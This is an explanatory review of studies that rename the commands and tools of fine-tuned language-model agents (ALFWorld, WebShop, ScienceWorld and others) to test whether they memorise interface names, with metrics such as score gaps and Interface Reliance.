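A language-model agent has an advantage here, because its prompt describes the interface from the start. But the theorem describes what success requires, which training may not produce. After training on a mixture such as AgentGym's, the agent might recognise ALFWorld by its numbered furniture instead of by its command list, and then recall the commands from memory. This approach would work in every training environment and satisfy the theorem, but it would not help with a new command list. If someone renamed ALFWorld's commands, the agent would still recognise the furniture and recall the old names.

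## Testing agents by renaming their actions

Researchers rename the commands in both the prompt and the environment, but keep the task the same, to test whether an agent reads its command list or has memorised it.

### How the test works

Gu and colleagues call their version of the test PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). It leaves the environment's own code untouched. A small program called a wrapper sits between the agent and the environment and translates in both directions:

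1. Before the agent sees the prompt or an observation, the wrapper replaces each original action name with a new one, for example `take` with `grab`.
2. The agent writes a command, such as `grab mug 1 from countertop 1`.
3. The wrapper turns this back into `take mug 1 from countertop 1`, and the environment executes it as usual.
4. If the agent writes the old name, the wrapper rejects the command and returns an error.

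The goals, objects, scoring and effects of each action all stay the same. The result of the test is the gap between two scores,

$$\Delta = \text{Score}_{\text{original}} - \text{Score}_{\text{renamed}}.$$

If an agent completes 60% of its tasks with the original names and 40% with the new ones, its score has dropped by 20 percentage points. New names can also make a task harder for an agent that has memorised nothing, so the test needs an untuned model for comparison. If the untuned model's score stays about the same and the tuned agent's falls, the tuned agent probably depended on the old names.

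Gu and colleagues used two sets of new names. The first consists of synonyms, which several reviewers checked for changes of meaning, though some are odd, such as `unseal` for `open` and `decant` for ScienceWorld's `pour`. The second consists of the symbols `z1`, `z2` and so on, which mean nothing without a description. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items, the wrapper also replaced action names in the running text of the prompt, which garbled some descriptions. The sentence that explains how to view the inventory, for example, contains the instruction "look-up the game z2 by z2".

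### Four small edits to ALFWorld

Fu and colleagues had earlier run a similar test on 134 ALFWorld tasks. They made four edits to the commands in the prompt, one at a time, and changed the environment to match. One edit replaced a verb, and the others changed a preposition, the word order or the spacing. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Edit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (untuned) | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
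|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| `heat`, `cool` and `clean` take `using` instead of `with` | 23.1 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| `go to` becomes `move to` | 24.6 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| `take … from …` becomes `from … take …` | 17.9 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| `countertop 1` becomes `countertop1`, and so on | 17.9 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 |
| Average of the four edits | 20.9 | 37.5 | 38.2 | 50.4 |

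AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, both trained on ALFWorld, lost 24 and 29 points on average. The untuned chat model lost only 1.5, so the edits themselves barely made the tasks harder.

The averages that Fu and colleagues publish (36.3, 36.9 and 48.5 for the three tuned agents) differ slightly from the averages over the four interface changes, because they also include the original score and a fifth "perturbation", which is a retraining experiment. Agent-FLAN, retrained without its ALFWorld data, completed 1.5% of the tasks. For AgentGym, they removed 5,350 of 14,485 samples, covering ALFWorld, BabyAI and ScienceWorld, and its success rate fell to 5.9% on ALFWorld, from 47.3% to 27.7% on BabyAI, and from 18.9% to 2.2% on ScienceWorld. Retraining shows that the agents' skill in these environments came largely from the removed samples, but not whether it depends on particular words. Including the high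 original score and the very low retraining score has little net effect on the averages but increases the standard deviation, which for Agent-FLAN is 22.0 in the paper and 13.8 over the four interface changes.

The size of a gap depends on how many tasks need the edited command. Swapping `with` for `using` affects only heating, cooling and washing, but an agent that keeps writing `with` will fail nearly every task that involves them. It can still find the object and pick it up, which would explain why Agent-FLAN's progress rate fell from 79.7% to 58.8%, a much smaller drop than in its success rate.

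Renaming `go to` to `move to` should have done the most damage, because almost every task needs that command. If the edited environment rejected `go to`, an agent that always wrote it would have scored close to zero. Agent-FLAN still completed 51.4% of the tasks, so it must have written `move to` most of the time, even though `go to` is probably the command it had practised most. In the small-transformer experiments, frequent practice made models more likely to rely on memory, but here it didn't stop the agent from switching.

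Fu and colleagues print part of a transcript for the reordered `take` command. Agent-FLAN wrote `take tomato 1 from countertop 1`, got the reply *Nothing happens*, and repeated the command on each of the next two turns. Some of the repetition may come from the copying effect that Gumaan measured, but the first attempt already used the old word order even though the prompt showed the new one.

AgentRefine did slightly better with the edits than without them. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to make decisions instead of memorising. But AgentRefine had never trained on ALFWorld, so it had no ALFWorld commands to memorise, and the untuned chat model was similarly stable. Training on corrected mistakes doesn't seem to explain the stability either. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 training samples, versions trained with and without the corrections both averaged between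 48% and 49% over the four edits. A fairer test would rename commands in the environments AgentRefine was trained on.

### Synonyms and symbols in sixteen environments

Gu and colleagues ran a much broader test, using six environments from the 2023 benchmark suite AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. On the AgentBench environments, they tested the AgentLM models, the Llama 2 models from AgentTuning.

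The most dramatic result comes from WebShop, where the score reflects how well the purchase matches the request. When the two commands, `search` and `click`, were renamed `query` and `select`, AgentLM-14B's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4. With symbols as the names, it fell to 3.1. The 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions also fell below 5. GPT-3.5 handled both sets of new names well, scoring 46.0 with the original names, 56.4 with the synonyms and 50.5 with the symbols. GPT-5-mini, which also lacks AgentLM's fine-tuning, fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with the symbols but still scored 34.2 with the synonyms. The synonym result is therefore better evidence of memorisation in AgentLM than the symbol result.

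Tajdini and colleagues found the same collapse with different synonyms. When they renamed the commands `find` and `press`, AgentLM-7B's reward dropped from 78.9 to 5.5. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one particular choice of synonyms.

The other AgentBench results vary more. In a database environment, AgentLM-70B fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms, while AgentLM-14B stayed at 38. AgentBench's ALFWorld test kept the verbs and changed only the labels that mark the agent's thoughts and actions, replacing THOUGHT and ACTION with `z1` and `z2`. AgentLM-14B's success rate still fell from 40% to zero. An agent can evidently memorise the layout of its replies as well as the names of commands.

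Agent-FLAN lost most of its score on WebShop but little elsewhere. Gu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the small losses may reflect Agent-FLAN's design, which tries to separate learning a format from learning to reason. A simpler explanation is that most of its other scores could not fall much, because it scored below 10 in four of the other five environments even with the original names.

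The AgentGym half is better controlled because it compares each agent with the model it was trained from. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on AgentGym's trajectories, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from Google's Gemma 3 family, and tested each one before and after training. Fu and colleagues instead compared agents fine-tuned from the base version of Llama 3 with the chat version.

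### Old names after a correction

When an agent in the AgentGym half used an old name, the error message supplied the new one. In two tasks, the agent then kept the old verb and changed only its object. In a WebShop task, an agent looking for a men's dress shirt wrote `click[delft]`. The error message marked `click` as invalid and gave `press` as the replacement, but the agent then wrote `click[xx-large]`. In an ALFWorld task, an agent had to find a CD and inspect it with a desk lamp. It guessed that the CD was on the desk and wrote `go to desk 1`. The error message gave `navigate to` as the correct action, but the agent then wrote `go to drawer 1`.

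Gu and colleagues counted how often the models still called actions by their old names. The table shows the average number of these calls per task for two of the models, first when the new names were synonyms and then when they were symbols.

| Agent | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, untuned | 0.15 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.43 / 0.00 |
| Gemma3-4B, tuned | 13.22 / 14.27 | 5.51 / 2.08 | 4.02 / 0.09 |
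| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 3.69 / 6.70 | 0.83 / 0.39 | 0.04 / 0.00 |

This is much stronger evidence of carry-over than the fork transcript. The old names occur in the training data, the wrapper removes them from the prompt, and the untuned models almost never write them. An agent that writes `go to` here therefore very likely learned it in training.

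The averages can still exaggerate how often agents recall old names from memory, because an agent can also copy an old name from its own failed call or from the error message. An average of 14 calls could mean that the agent used an old name in every task, or that it got stuck in a loop in some of them. The share of tasks with at least one old-name call would distinguish these cases, but Gu and colleagues report only the average.

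Untuned models can also keep using old labels. In SQLGym, where agents write database queries, the renaming changed the label at the top of a code block from `sql` to `query`. After this change, untuned Gemma3-4B still used `sql` 6.91 times per task, compared with 0.41 for the tuned version. The untuned model had presumably learned the old label from ordinary code.

Calls to old names don't explain every fall in score either. On ALFWorld, tuned Gemma3-4B made fewer of these calls with symbols than with synonyms, yet its success rate was lower with symbols (4.5% against 10.5%). Some of its other failures may have come from choosing the wrong symbol. Counting old-name calls also doesn't show which name an agent would prefer if both worked. A separate measure, *Interface Reliance*, is used for that.

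### How much of the training gain survives

A large gap doesn't mean that training was useless. The tuned agent may still do better than the untuned model under the new names. A useful measure is the share of the training gain that survives,

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{renamed}} - U_{\text{renamed}}}{T_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{original}}},$$

where $T$ is the tuned agent's score and $U$ is the untuned model's.

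With the original names, training raised Qwen3-8B's score on ScienceWorld from 60.1 to 86.2, a gain of 26.1 points. With the new names, the untuned model scored 55.3 (synonyms) and 50.8 (symbols), an average of 53.0, while the tuned agent scored 67.1 and 59.5, an average of 63.3. The gain with the new names was therefore about 10.3 points, or 39% of the original gain. Subtracting the untuned model's score removes most of the general difficulty of the new names, which lowered that model's average score by 7 points.

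The same calculation from Gu and colleagues' scores gives very different answers in other environments:

| Environment | Model | Gain, original names | Gain, new names | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Gemma3-4B | 23.0 | 1.5 | 7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | −12.5 | none |
| ScienceWorld | Gemma3-4B | 33.9 | 10.3 | 30% |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-8B | 26.1 | 10.3 | 39% |
| WebShop | Gemma3-4B | 57.4 | 49.0 | 85% |
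| WebShop | Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 91% |

On ALFWorld, Gemma3-4B lost almost all of its gain from training when the actions were renamed. Its success rate rose from 7.5% to 30.5% in training but averaged only 7.5% with the new names, compared with 6% for the untuned version. On WebShop, Qwen3-8B rose from 10.8 to 86.4 in training and still averaged 82.6 with the new names, so it had learned something about shopping that didn't depend on the words `search` and `click`.

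When the names were changed, Qwen3-8B did worse on ALFWorld with training than without it, averaging 37% against 49.5% over two sets of new names. The larger Qwen3-14B also did worse with training, at 40% against 47%. Testing only the original names would have suggested that training helped both models a little. The test has 200 tasks, so a gain of 5 points could be chance, but the 12.5-point deficit is less likely to be.

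The surviving share of the gain also depends on which model is the baseline. In Fu and colleagues' test, Agent-FLAN beat the Llama 3 chat model by 44.8 points with the original commands and by 17.3 on average with the edited ones, so 39% of the gain survived. The version of Agent-FLAN retrained without ALFWorld data might be a better baseline, since it had the same starting point and nearly the same training, but Fu and colleagues didn't test it on the edited commands. If it had scored 1.5% there too, the surviving share would be 56%.

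Some of the success an agent keeps after its commands are renamed could come from a memorised order for searching rooms, which works equally well whatever the commands are called. Its success therefore doesn't necessarily show that it understands them.

### Why environments differ

Gu and colleagues attribute the differences to the number of commands an agent must learn and the amount of training data it has. A "loose" environment has few commands and many examples, which gives the agent a chance to learn what each command does. WebShop, for example, has two commands and 3,930 training trajectories. In a "high-pressure" environment, the agent must learn many commands at once and relies on surface patterns instead. ALFWorld has 13 commands and 2,420 trajectories, and ScienceWorld has 26 commands and 2,120 trajectories.

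They also point out that a small set of commands makes recovery easier, which seems plausible given the error messages. A WebShop agent that has been corrected on both commands has seen all the new commands, while a ScienceWorld agent might need two dozen corrections, each of which uses a turn. In SQLGym, the agent usually acts only once, so mistakes can't accumulate.

Weather, an environment where agents look up forecasts and past temperatures, doesn't fit the explanation. It has 19 functions and only 311 training trajectories, which should put it under more pressure than ALFWorld or ScienceWorld. Yet the tuned agents called functions by their old names at most 0.05 times per task. The test has only 20 tasks, so the scores are too noisy to settle the question.

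The severity of carry-over only partly matches how much practice the agent had with each command. Multiplying the number of trajectories by their average length and dividing by the number of commands gives about 2,500 turns per command in ALFWorld and 1,600 in ScienceWorld, where carry-over was severe. The figures are lower in BabyAI (580) and Weather (90), where old-name calls were rare, as expected if frequent repetition favours memory. But the agent had the most practice in WebShop, about 9,900 turns per command, and most of the gain survived there.

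The environment alone doesn't easily explain the WebShop results, because AgentLM collapsed there and the Qwen3 agents didn't. AgentLM's training data had only 351 WebShop trajectories, so Gu and colleagues' account, in which more examples lead to better understanding, could explain the difference. However, AgentLM is also built on a much older model. Training Qwen3-8B on the same 351 trajectories would help to separate the two possible causes.

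Longer training on the same data has mixed effects. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through AgentLM's data. At first, its database score rose with the original names and its scores fell with new names, but the scores with new names later recovered. In a separate run on ScienceWorld, the gap between scores with original and new names lasted through all eight passes.

### Renaming the tools of a satellite-image agent

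One fine-tuned agent showed no loss of performance in a renaming test. In *EO-Gym*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an environment for questions about satellite images, with 35 tools that crop images, fetch older ones or measure vegetation. They used 7,642 trajectories to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that accepts images. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 42% to 65%, and its chance of at least one correct answer in three attempts rose from 49% to 74%.

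Ma and colleagues then renamed every tool. The tuned agent scored 66% with one attempt and 75% with three, and it still made 0.003 failed calls per question. They conclude that the agent relies on what the tools do rather than on memorised strings.

The renaming was mild, though, because it changed only the first word of each name. `compute_vegetation_mask` became `derive_vegetation_mask`, and `get` became `access` throughout. An agent that had learned to associate certain questions with the words "vegetation mask" could still find the right tool without reading its description. The result does show that the agent copied the new first word instead of writing the old one, which AgentLM failed to do with two commands.

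The training setup may have helped the agent cope with the new names. When GPT-4.1 produced the training trajectories, its tool list contained only the tools relevant to each task. If the fine-tuning prompts kept those lists, the interface text varied between examples, which would have encouraged the agent to use it. The test also used short lists of relevant tools, so there were fewer wrong tools to choose from. Ma and colleagues didn't run the untuned model with the new names, so we don't know how much of the gain from fine-tuning remained after the renaming, but probably nearly all of it did.

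A harder test replaces the whole name. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow required procedures, includes a test set that gives generic arithmetic tools new names from fields such as medicine, finance and logistics, and renames their arguments as well. One tool, for example, is called `enumerate_patients(intake_seed)` but still does the same arithmetic. An agent can't find that tool by looking for a familiar word, and the new name may suggest the wrong purpose.

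## Letting the agent choose between an old and a new name

Gu and colleagues built a second version of PIPE to measure which name an agent prefers. In this version, every action has two names, the one from training and a synonym. In the KnowledgeGraph environment, where agents answer questions from a database of linked facts, the prompt lists `get_relations` and gives `list_relations` as its alias. Both names run the same operation, so a steady preference for one can't come from what the action does.

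The agent's choice could come from the order of the list, though. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a choice between two tools that did the same job. In a task about placing orders, when the tools differed only in name, every model called the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. The models chose the more common name about half the time, as they would if they ignored the names.

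Gu and colleagues control for name order by running every environment twice, once with the old names first and once with the synonyms first. An agent that always picks whichever name comes first will use the old names in one run and the synonyms in the other.

### From counts to a score

For each task $k$, let $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ and $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ be the number of calls under the old and the new name. Interface Reliance (IR) over $K$ tasks is

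$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right).$$

This is the geometric mean of the ratios for the individual tasks. The added 1 avoids division by zero. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and a higher value means that the agent favours the training-time names. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| Task | Old-name calls | New-name calls | Ratio after adding 1 |
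|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The geometric mean is $(10 \times 2.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 2.9$. Dividing total old-name calls by total new-name calls gives $15/3 = 5$. The second figure is higher because task A supplies half of all calls. If the agent had got stuck in task A and made 90 old-name calls instead of nine, the ratio of totals would have risen to 32, but IR would have risen only to 6.1.

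Gu and colleagues want each task to count as roughly one piece of evidence, because an agent that starts a task with one name tends to stay with it, so nine calls may reflect a single choice. In their appendix, they argue mainly against a different alternative, the arithmetic mean of the ratios, which is 4.5 in the example. In some BabyAI tasks, GPT-3.5 made 20 calls, all with the old name, while in others it made only one call, with the new name. For one task of each kind, the arithmetic mean is 10.75 and the ratio of totals is 20, so their objection applies even more strongly to the ratio of totals.

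The IR for the same two tasks is 3.2, although the agent chose each name once. Long tasks still count for more, but the effect is smaller. An agent that makes $n$ calls in every task and always uses the old name gets an IR of $n+1$, so its score depends on task length. Gu and colleagues suggest reading an IR of 3 as using the old name about three times as often, but an agent that makes two old-name calls per task and no new-name calls also gets 3. Reporting the share of tasks in which the agent's *first* call used the old name would avoid this problem.

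The paper also describes two ways of combining the two orders. The main text averages the counts from both runs and then takes the ratio, while the appendix calculates a logarithmic score for each run and averages the scores. Suppose an agent always takes the first-listed name, and makes 20 calls in a task when the old names come first but only two when the new names do. The main text's method gives 5.5 for that task and the appendix's gives 2.6, although an agent with no preference for old or new names should get 1. Running both orders therefore removes the effect of position fully only if the runs are about equally long.

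### What tuned agents prefer

The clearest results come from the four models that Gu and colleagues tested before and after training on AgentGym's trajectories. The table shows their IR.

| Model | ScienceWorld, untuned | ScienceWorld, tuned | ALFWorld, untuned | ALFWorld, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.88 | 7.69 | 0.99 | 4.37 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.22 | 4.20 | 0.99 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
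| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 3.94 | 1.02 | 1.13 |

Training raised IR in all eight comparisons. On ScienceWorld, the untuned models leaned towards the synonyms, so comparing a tuned model's IR with 1 understates the effect of training. Gemma3-4B had the highest IR after training, but Gemma3-12B's IR rose more, 19-fold compared with about ninefold for the smaller model.

AgentLM has much higher scores on AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, with 15.5 for the 13-billion-parameter model (which the renaming results call AgentLM-14B) and 9.9 for the 70-billion one. GPT-3.5 and untuned Qwen3-14B scored 0.96 and 1.23. This test renames only the labels for thoughts and actions, not commands such as `go to` or `take`, so the agent was choosing between two pairs of labels, THOUGHT/ACTION and THINK/MOVE. Once it has written a label, it can copy that label from its own previous turn.

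An IR of 15.5 is probably the highest the agent could have scored on these tasks. Gu and colleagues recalculated IR with 0.5 and 2 in place of the added 1, and got 29.8 and 8.3. All three values are consistent with an agent that writes an old label about 14 or 15 times per task and never writes a new one. The same behaviour would have produced a higher score on longer tasks.

Mere exposure to a tool in training can make a model prefer that tool, but usually less strongly than this. In *BiasBusters* (2025), extra pretraining on text about one tool raised the model's selection rate for that tool by about 12 percentage points, but it never became the dominant choice.

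In other environments, IR stayed close to 1 after training. It was between 0.97 and 0.99 in the word game Wordle for all four AgentGym-trained models, and 1.01 and 1.03 in KnowledgeGraph for the two AgentLM models. In the preprint's abstract, Gu and colleagues write that agent tuning "substantially amplifies" the use of interface shortcuts. The wording of the conference abstract fits these results better. There they write that agent tuning "can amplify" reliance on the training interface and that the sharp falls occur in "several environments".

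### The WebShop puzzle

On WebShop, AgentLM-13B has an IR of 1.00 and AgentLM-70B has an IR of 0.93. By this measure, they show little or no preference between the command names `search` and `query`. Yet both agents' WebShop scores collapsed when only the new names were available.

An agent's preference for the old names doesn't always match how much its performance depends on them. GPT-3.5 had an IR of 2.72 in OperatingSystem, an environment where agents type shell commands, so it favoured `bash`, `finish` and `answer` over `exec`, `done` and `reply`. But when Gu and colleagues removed the old names, its score rose from 34.0 to 34.7 with the synonyms and to 43.8 with the symbols. This also makes AgentLM-70B's IR of 3.90 in the same environment weaker evidence of memorisation. Tuned Qwen3-14B showed the opposite pattern on ALFWorld, where its IR was only 1.13 but its success rate fell by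 an average of 15 points under renaming.

The two-name prompt may itself help AgentLM understand the new name. If the prompt gives `query` as an alias of `search`, an agent that learned `search` in training can work out what `query` does without understanding the description, and could then use either name. The renaming test removes the old name, so the agent has to rely on the description alone. If this explanation is right, AgentLM does depend on the old name, but only needs to see it somewhere in the prompt, and IR can't detect that kind of dependence.

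An agent can get an IR of 1 by mixing the two names evenly within each task, or by using only the old name in half its tasks and only the new one in the other half. The untuned models seem to have done something like the latter on ALFWorld. Their IR was about 1, but the arithmetic means in the appendix were between 7.9 and 9.3, and even mixing within each task would give a mean close to 1. (The appendix seems to use the ratio upside down, since several of its means for tuned models are lower than the geometric means, which is impossible for the same numbers. The argument works either way up.) Given what Li and colleagues found about position, these models may simply have taken whichever name came first.

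An agent that makes no recognisable calls also gets an IR of 1, because each task then contributes $(0+1)/(0+1)$. AgentLM-70B must have made some recognisable calls on WebShop, or its score would have been exactly 1. AgentLM-13B scored 1.00 with all three smoothing constants, which would happen if it always followed the order of the list or if it made no recognisable calls.

New names can also disrupt an agent's behaviour even when it doesn't write the old ones. Gu and colleagues print one such failure from the database environment, where the new name for submitting an answer was `Reply`. The agent used `Reply` correctly, but it submitted a column heading, "Total", instead of the number of medals the question asked for. It then invented two more questions from the user and answered them. Judged only by the names it used, the agent had switched successfully to the new interface. Something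 similar could have happened on WebShop, but the published counts of old-name calls cover only the AgentGym environments, so they don't show how often AgentLM wrote `search` or `click` after the renaming.

Tajdini and colleagues also tested AgentLM-7B, the smallest model in the family, after swapping the names of the two WebShop commands so that each name suggested the other action. The agent's reward fell to zero. It evidently relied on the names rather than the prompt's descriptions of them. However, they don't report the same test on an untuned model, which the swap could also confuse because `search` and `click` have ordinary English meanings.

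The second clue counts against the idea that AgentLM-7B needs the old words as a translation. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral identifiers such as `function_01`, the agent scored 75.7, almost as much as the 78.9 it scored with the original names, so it can shop without seeing `search` or `click`. This is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' finding that the same model scored 2.4 when the commands were called `z1` and `z2`. The two groups may have presented the commands differently. Tajdini and colleagues' program renames every reference to a command, including those in earlier turns, while Gu and colleagues describe rewriting the initial prompt and the observations. If any sample replies in the prompt kept the old names, the agent would have received contradictory instructions.

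The cause of the WebShop collapse is still unknown, but the task scores from the two-name runs would narrow it down. If AgentLM scores well with `query` listed first and uses that name, it can work with the new names as long as the old ones are also listed. If it scores close to zero, we can learn very little from its IR. Until those scores are available, a low IR isn't a reason to skip the renaming test.

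### Eight passes through the training data

In the eight-pass training runs, Gu and colleagues also measured IR for each *checkpoint*, the version of the model saved after each pass, or epoch.

In the database environment, Qwen3-8B's IR rose early on, while its original score improved and its renamed scores fell. The original score alone showed steady improvement, but part of that improvement came from the model relying more on the original names. IR fell slightly when the renamed scores later recovered.

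The recovery was weaker in OperatingSystem and appeared mainly with the meaningless symbols. Gu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is harder to overcome when names carry no meaning, but this result suggests that it is easier.

On ScienceWorld, where the gap never closed, IR also stayed high for both models trained there, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B, and it was higher for Gemma3-4B throughout. The AgentGym models had only one pass through their data, but these results suggest that more training would not have taught them what the commands mean, at least on ScienceWorld.

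These curves matter when developers choose which of several saved checkpoints to keep, which they often do by test score. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a checkpoint after two epochs scores 45 with the original names and 25 with new ones, while another after six epochs scores 44 and 40. A developer who looked only at the scores with the original names would keep the first checkpoint for a one-point lead that could easily be noise, and the agent would score 15 points lower than the alternative once the commands were renamed.

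A better rule is to set aside the checkpoints whose original score is clearly worse and pick the one with the best renamed score from the rest. The final test should use different synonyms, since the chosen checkpoint may happen to suit the ones used to select it. IR is a useful second signal because a rise during training can reveal a growing preference for the old names before the agent fails any tasks because of it. But the choice shouldn't rest on IR alone, since the WebShop results show that a developer who selected for an IR near 1 could end up with AgentLM.

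## Other causes of invalid actions and falling scores

Nobody has yet explained why AgentLM's score fell sharply on WebShop, and memorised names are only one possible cause. Unfamiliar names can make a task harder for any model, and a parser can reject a sensible answer because of its wording. Models with no agent tuning also invent commands, which they can't have learned from agent trajectories.

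### The cost of unfamiliar names

A name such as `open` already suggests what the action does, whereas with `z4` the model has to look up the description every time.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, measured this effect on planning tasks, where a model reads a formal description of objects and permitted actions and writes a complete plan. They generated 360 new tasks, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. Then they replaced the name of every action, object and property with a random string.

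| Model | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Losses vary so much between models that one model's loss is a poor guide to another's, which is another reason to compare a tuned agent with the same model before tuning. Losses are also hard to compare when a score falls to near zero. GPT-4.1 lost 20 tasks and Gemini lost 14, but GPT-4.1 had no more tasks to lose, so these figures may understate the difference between them.

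Testing on new tasks doesn't rule out every kind of memory. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight puzzle types, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from their rules alone. But it lost seven tasks overall in those four types and seven in the other four, so recognition probably doesn't explain why it coped so well. It also wrote far more reasoning with the random strings and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens. An agent with a fixed limit on turns or tokens could fail just because it ran out.

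Unfamiliar names can also increase the number of invalid actions. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the predicates in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. Predicates are the terms that describe the state of the puzzle, such as `on-table`. With all of them renamed, a language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused to write a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible at that point in the plan.

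A rise in invalid actions after renaming is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless those actions use the old names. The untuned models in Gu and colleagues' tests almost never wrote the old names.

### Graders that require a particular name

The best study of what a renaming test measures comes from outside agent research. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system with many interacting parts may behave. A program called TLC checks a specification by exploring every state the system can reach. The 111 tasks came from public code repositories, so the models might have seen the answers in training.

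When the researchers renamed the identifiers, Claude Opus 4.8's share of correct answers fell from 28.3% to 18.2%, and GPT-5's fell from 9.2% to 7.0%. Researchers usually interpret such a drop as a sign of recall.

Most of the drop came from the grading. TLC looks up properties by name, and the benchmark's configuration files often require names that aren't in the task description. For example, one task describes a barrier where processes wait for each other. To pass, the answer has to define `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`, neither of which is in the description. A model can guess `TypeOK` because it is very common in TLA+ specifications. After renaming, the required names were `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, which no model could guess. The configuration required at least one unstated name in 78 of the 111 tasks, and on those tasks Opus fell from 11.3% to zero.

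The researchers then built a grader that ignores names and compares the answer's behaviour with the reference specification's. On the 90 tasks it covers, Opus's drop shrank from 10.4 points to 3.1, and GPT-5's from 2.4 to zero. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's remaining drop runs from −0.9 to 7.3 points, so the new names may still have lowered its score by a few points.

Opus was also given the first 40% of each published file and asked to continue it, as a direct test of recall. For 46 files, its continuation shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the original. This overlap doesn't by itself show memory, because TLA+ files contain a lot of standard text, and the same thing happened with 25 of the renamed copies, which exist nowhere online. Opus's score didn't fall more on the tasks whose files it could continue.

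An agent's environment can also cause invalid actions if its parser requires a new name that the prompt leaves out. A strict parser can also make an agent fail a task because of an ordinary habit. For example, untuned Gemma3-4B's score in SQLGym fell from 9 to 1 when it kept writing `sql`.

### Seen and unseen tasks

To separate memory from the cost of new names, Bisharat and colleagues controlled what the models had seen. They split the tasks randomly into two halves and fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, one on each half. Both copies also trained on 292 other specifications. Every test task was then familiar to one copy and new to the other. They did the same with Gemma 4 31B, whose results with the behaviour-based grader show how the calculation works:

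| Gemma 4 31B, % correct | Original names | New names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task seen in training | 22.0 | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| Task not seen | 14.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |

If new names cost the same on seen and unseen tasks, then subtracting one drop from the other leaves the part due to memory. This is a *difference in differences*,

$$\mathrm{DiD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\big[(c_s-r_s)_{\text{seen}} - (c_s-r_s)_{\text{unseen}}\big],$$

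where $c_s$ and $r_s$ are the pass rates on task $s$ with the original and the new names. For Gemma, it is $4.9 - 1.3 = 3.6$ points.

Renaming lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points on unseen tasks (95% interval 2.0 to 8.4) and by 3.3 points more than that on seen tasks (−0.2 to 7.3). About 60% of the drop on seen tasks therefore also appeared on tasks the copy had never trained on. Testing only the seen tasks and attributing the whole drop to memory would have overestimated memory's effect by a factor of about 2.5.

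Longer answers don't fully explain the drop on unseen tasks. Random names take more tokens, and the fine-tuned models had to stop after 1,024 tokens, but the drop was larger, at 9.8 points, on the 43 tasks where no answer reached that limit.

With pass rates this low, 90 tasks are too few to measure the memory part well. The researchers therefore also measured *likelihood*, the average log-probability a model gives each token of the reference specification, which works even when the model rarely writes a correct answer. For 108 of 110 tasks, the Qwen copy that had trained on the task gave its specification a higher likelihood than the other copy did. The average advantage was 0.34 per token, which makes each token about 40% more probable. With the new names, the advantage fell to 0.18, or about 20%, and it shrank on all 110 tasks. Gemma's results were nearly the same.

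Part of the loss was on tokens that the renaming hadn't changed, such as keywords and operators, where the advantage fell by 0.07 from 0.31. The familiar names had apparently helped the model recall the text around them.

Some of the 4.9 points could reflect a memory of how TLA+ authors name things, so Bisharat and colleagues go too far when they write that memory plays no part in the drop on unseen tasks. Qwen may have been trained on the public files before fine-tuning, and both copies had trained on 292 specifications with the usual naming conventions, as the researchers acknowledge.

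For agents, this objection is decisive. ALFWorld's unseen tasks use the same commands as its training tasks. An agent that has memorised `go to` would lose points on both, so subtracting one drop from the other would remove the effect the test is meant to measure. To measure memory of command names, researchers need two copies of the model trained on different names.

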